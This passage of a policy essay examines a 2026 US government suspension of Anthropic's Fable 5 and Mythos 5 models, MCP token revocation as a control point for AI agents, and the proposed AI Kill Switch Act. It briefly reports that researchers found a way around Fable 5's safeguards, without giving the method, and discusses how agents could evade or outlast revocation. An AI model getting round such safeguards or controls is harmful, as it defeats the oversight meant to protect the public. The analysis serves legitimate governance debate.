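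Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but applied the order to foreigners in general. It also questions whether a company exports a model by answering a prompt, since the user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Rozenshtein found the authority at least plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

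The two sides also disagreed about the danger. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

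Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 returned only for approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen if they refuse. The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. By October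 it was still unclear which models the framework covers (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Lawfare, 2026).

The Commerce Department wrote to the one company that could turn the models off, so it didn't need MCP's maintainers, AAIF or any tool server. MCP probably made the withdrawal less disruptive for customers, who could switch to another model without rebuilding their connections to tools, but anyone who had been misusing Fable 5 could switch just as easily.

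### What a protocol could add to an order

An order to a developer works for a model that the developer hosts. It does little about a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control once they publish the weights. A protocol offers a second place to act, because an agent usually needs credentials to reach valuable tools, wherever its model runs. Revoking those credentials could work like this:

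1. Someone with authority tells a login service that a particular client or account must lose access.
2. The login service stops issuing new access tokens, the temporary credentials that the client attaches to its calls, and cancels the existing ones.
3. The tool server learns of the change by checking each token with the login service, by receiving a notice, or by waiting for the token to expire.
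4. The server refuses the agent's next call.

OAuth already has specifications for cancelling tokens and for checking whether a token is still valid, and the OpenID Foundation has one for sending notices between services. But many servers don't check every token, so a cancelled token can keep working until it expires. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds could make many calls in that time.

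| Token lifetime | Most calls after revocation | Average, if revocation comes at a random time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8,640 | 4,320 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 180 |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 15 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 3 |

Short-lived tokens are worth having even if no government issues an order, because they would also limit the damage if someone stole the assistant's credentials for the invoice folder.

Revoking access through MCP can't single out one model, because MCP's credentials can identify an account and a client application but not the model behind them. To refuse Fable 5 in June, a tool server would have had to refuse every assistant that might be using it, including those running models the order didn't cover. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and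 model, and checking it at every critical operation. If a hosting company vouched for the model, a server could then block one model and accept others. Someone running a downloaded model at home could still lie about it, unless the hardware supplied the evidence.

A field for the user's nationality might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 available to Americans. But login services everywhere would have to verify and store people's nationality, which most have no other reason to know. Making one kind of order easier to follow doesn't seem to justify that.

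Revoking credentials has no effect on servers that don't require them, which were about two fifths of the live servers in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. Revocation can also cover only part of a chain of delegated work. If the assistant has already handed the invoice job to the bookkeeping firm, cancelling the assistant's token doesn't cancel the one held by the firm's agent, which continues the deletions.

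### Who could order a revocation

Today the user can withdraw an assistant's access, the server's operator can block an account, and the company that runs the login service can cancel tokens. MCP's maintainers can't do any of this for other people's servers. Their registry lists servers, not clients, and adding a revocation message to the specification wouldn't give them legal authority to send one.

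Congress is considering a clearer power over developers in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill differs from June's letter in several ways (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

| | Letter of 12 June | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced |
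|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Reason | National security, without published details | A defined incident, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Action | Licence requirement for all foreign nationals | Proportionate measures, from suspending one account to a full shutdown |
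| Explanation | The government didn't publish one | A report to Congress |
| Challenge | Export law excludes most ordinary court review | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days, and access to an appeals court |

The bill probably wouldn't have allowed the June order. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and as far as was publicly known, researchers had found a weakness but nobody had reported serious harm. Supporters of the order will see that as a gap. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so the Secretary couldn't use it to make an ordinary tool server or login service revoke anything.

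### One authority or many

Speed is the best reason to have a single authority. Anthropic's models were unavailable within hours of the letter. A change to MCP takes months, and thousands of server operators would each have to install it. An agent that breaks into one company and moves on to the next may also look harmless to each operator, so somebody has to connect the reports and be able to act on them. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

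But when a single authority is wrong, the effects are large. The June order took a product from hundreds of millions of people on evidence the two sides still interpret differently. It also came from an administration already fighting Anthropic in court. The Center for American Progress warns that, without public rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and withhold it from the other. At a summit in June, President Macron of France warned that a switch the US can flip overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. A switch that worked through a protocol would be even more dangerous, because anyone who stole its key could stop agents from many companies at once.

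Dispersing authority keeps errors smaller and leaves decisions to people who know more of the facts. The operator of the invoice server can block deletions and still let people read their files, an option that officials in Washington would probably not think of. But many operators will do nothing, either because they miss the warning or because they prefer to keep the customer.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) draws what may be the useful distinction, between a governance process and simple discretion. A process has published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and someone who answers for them. De Mooy notes that the government has long published such thresholds in export rules, including those for encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

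Web security is a partial model for combining speed with dispersed control. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. No central authority could revoke trust in DigiNotar everywhere, but the main browser makers each did so in their own browsers within days of the news. They could move quickly because there were only a few of them and they already had a way to block an issuer's certificates.

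Agent protocols could copy that arrangement. A public body would publish signed warnings that name a client or credential and give the reason, and the large login services and makers of assistants would decide whether to act on them. In rare emergencies, when waiting for their decisions is too risky, a law could make a warning binding for a few days. The order should then lapse unless a court renews it, so that a mistaken order would end even if no official admitted the mistake.
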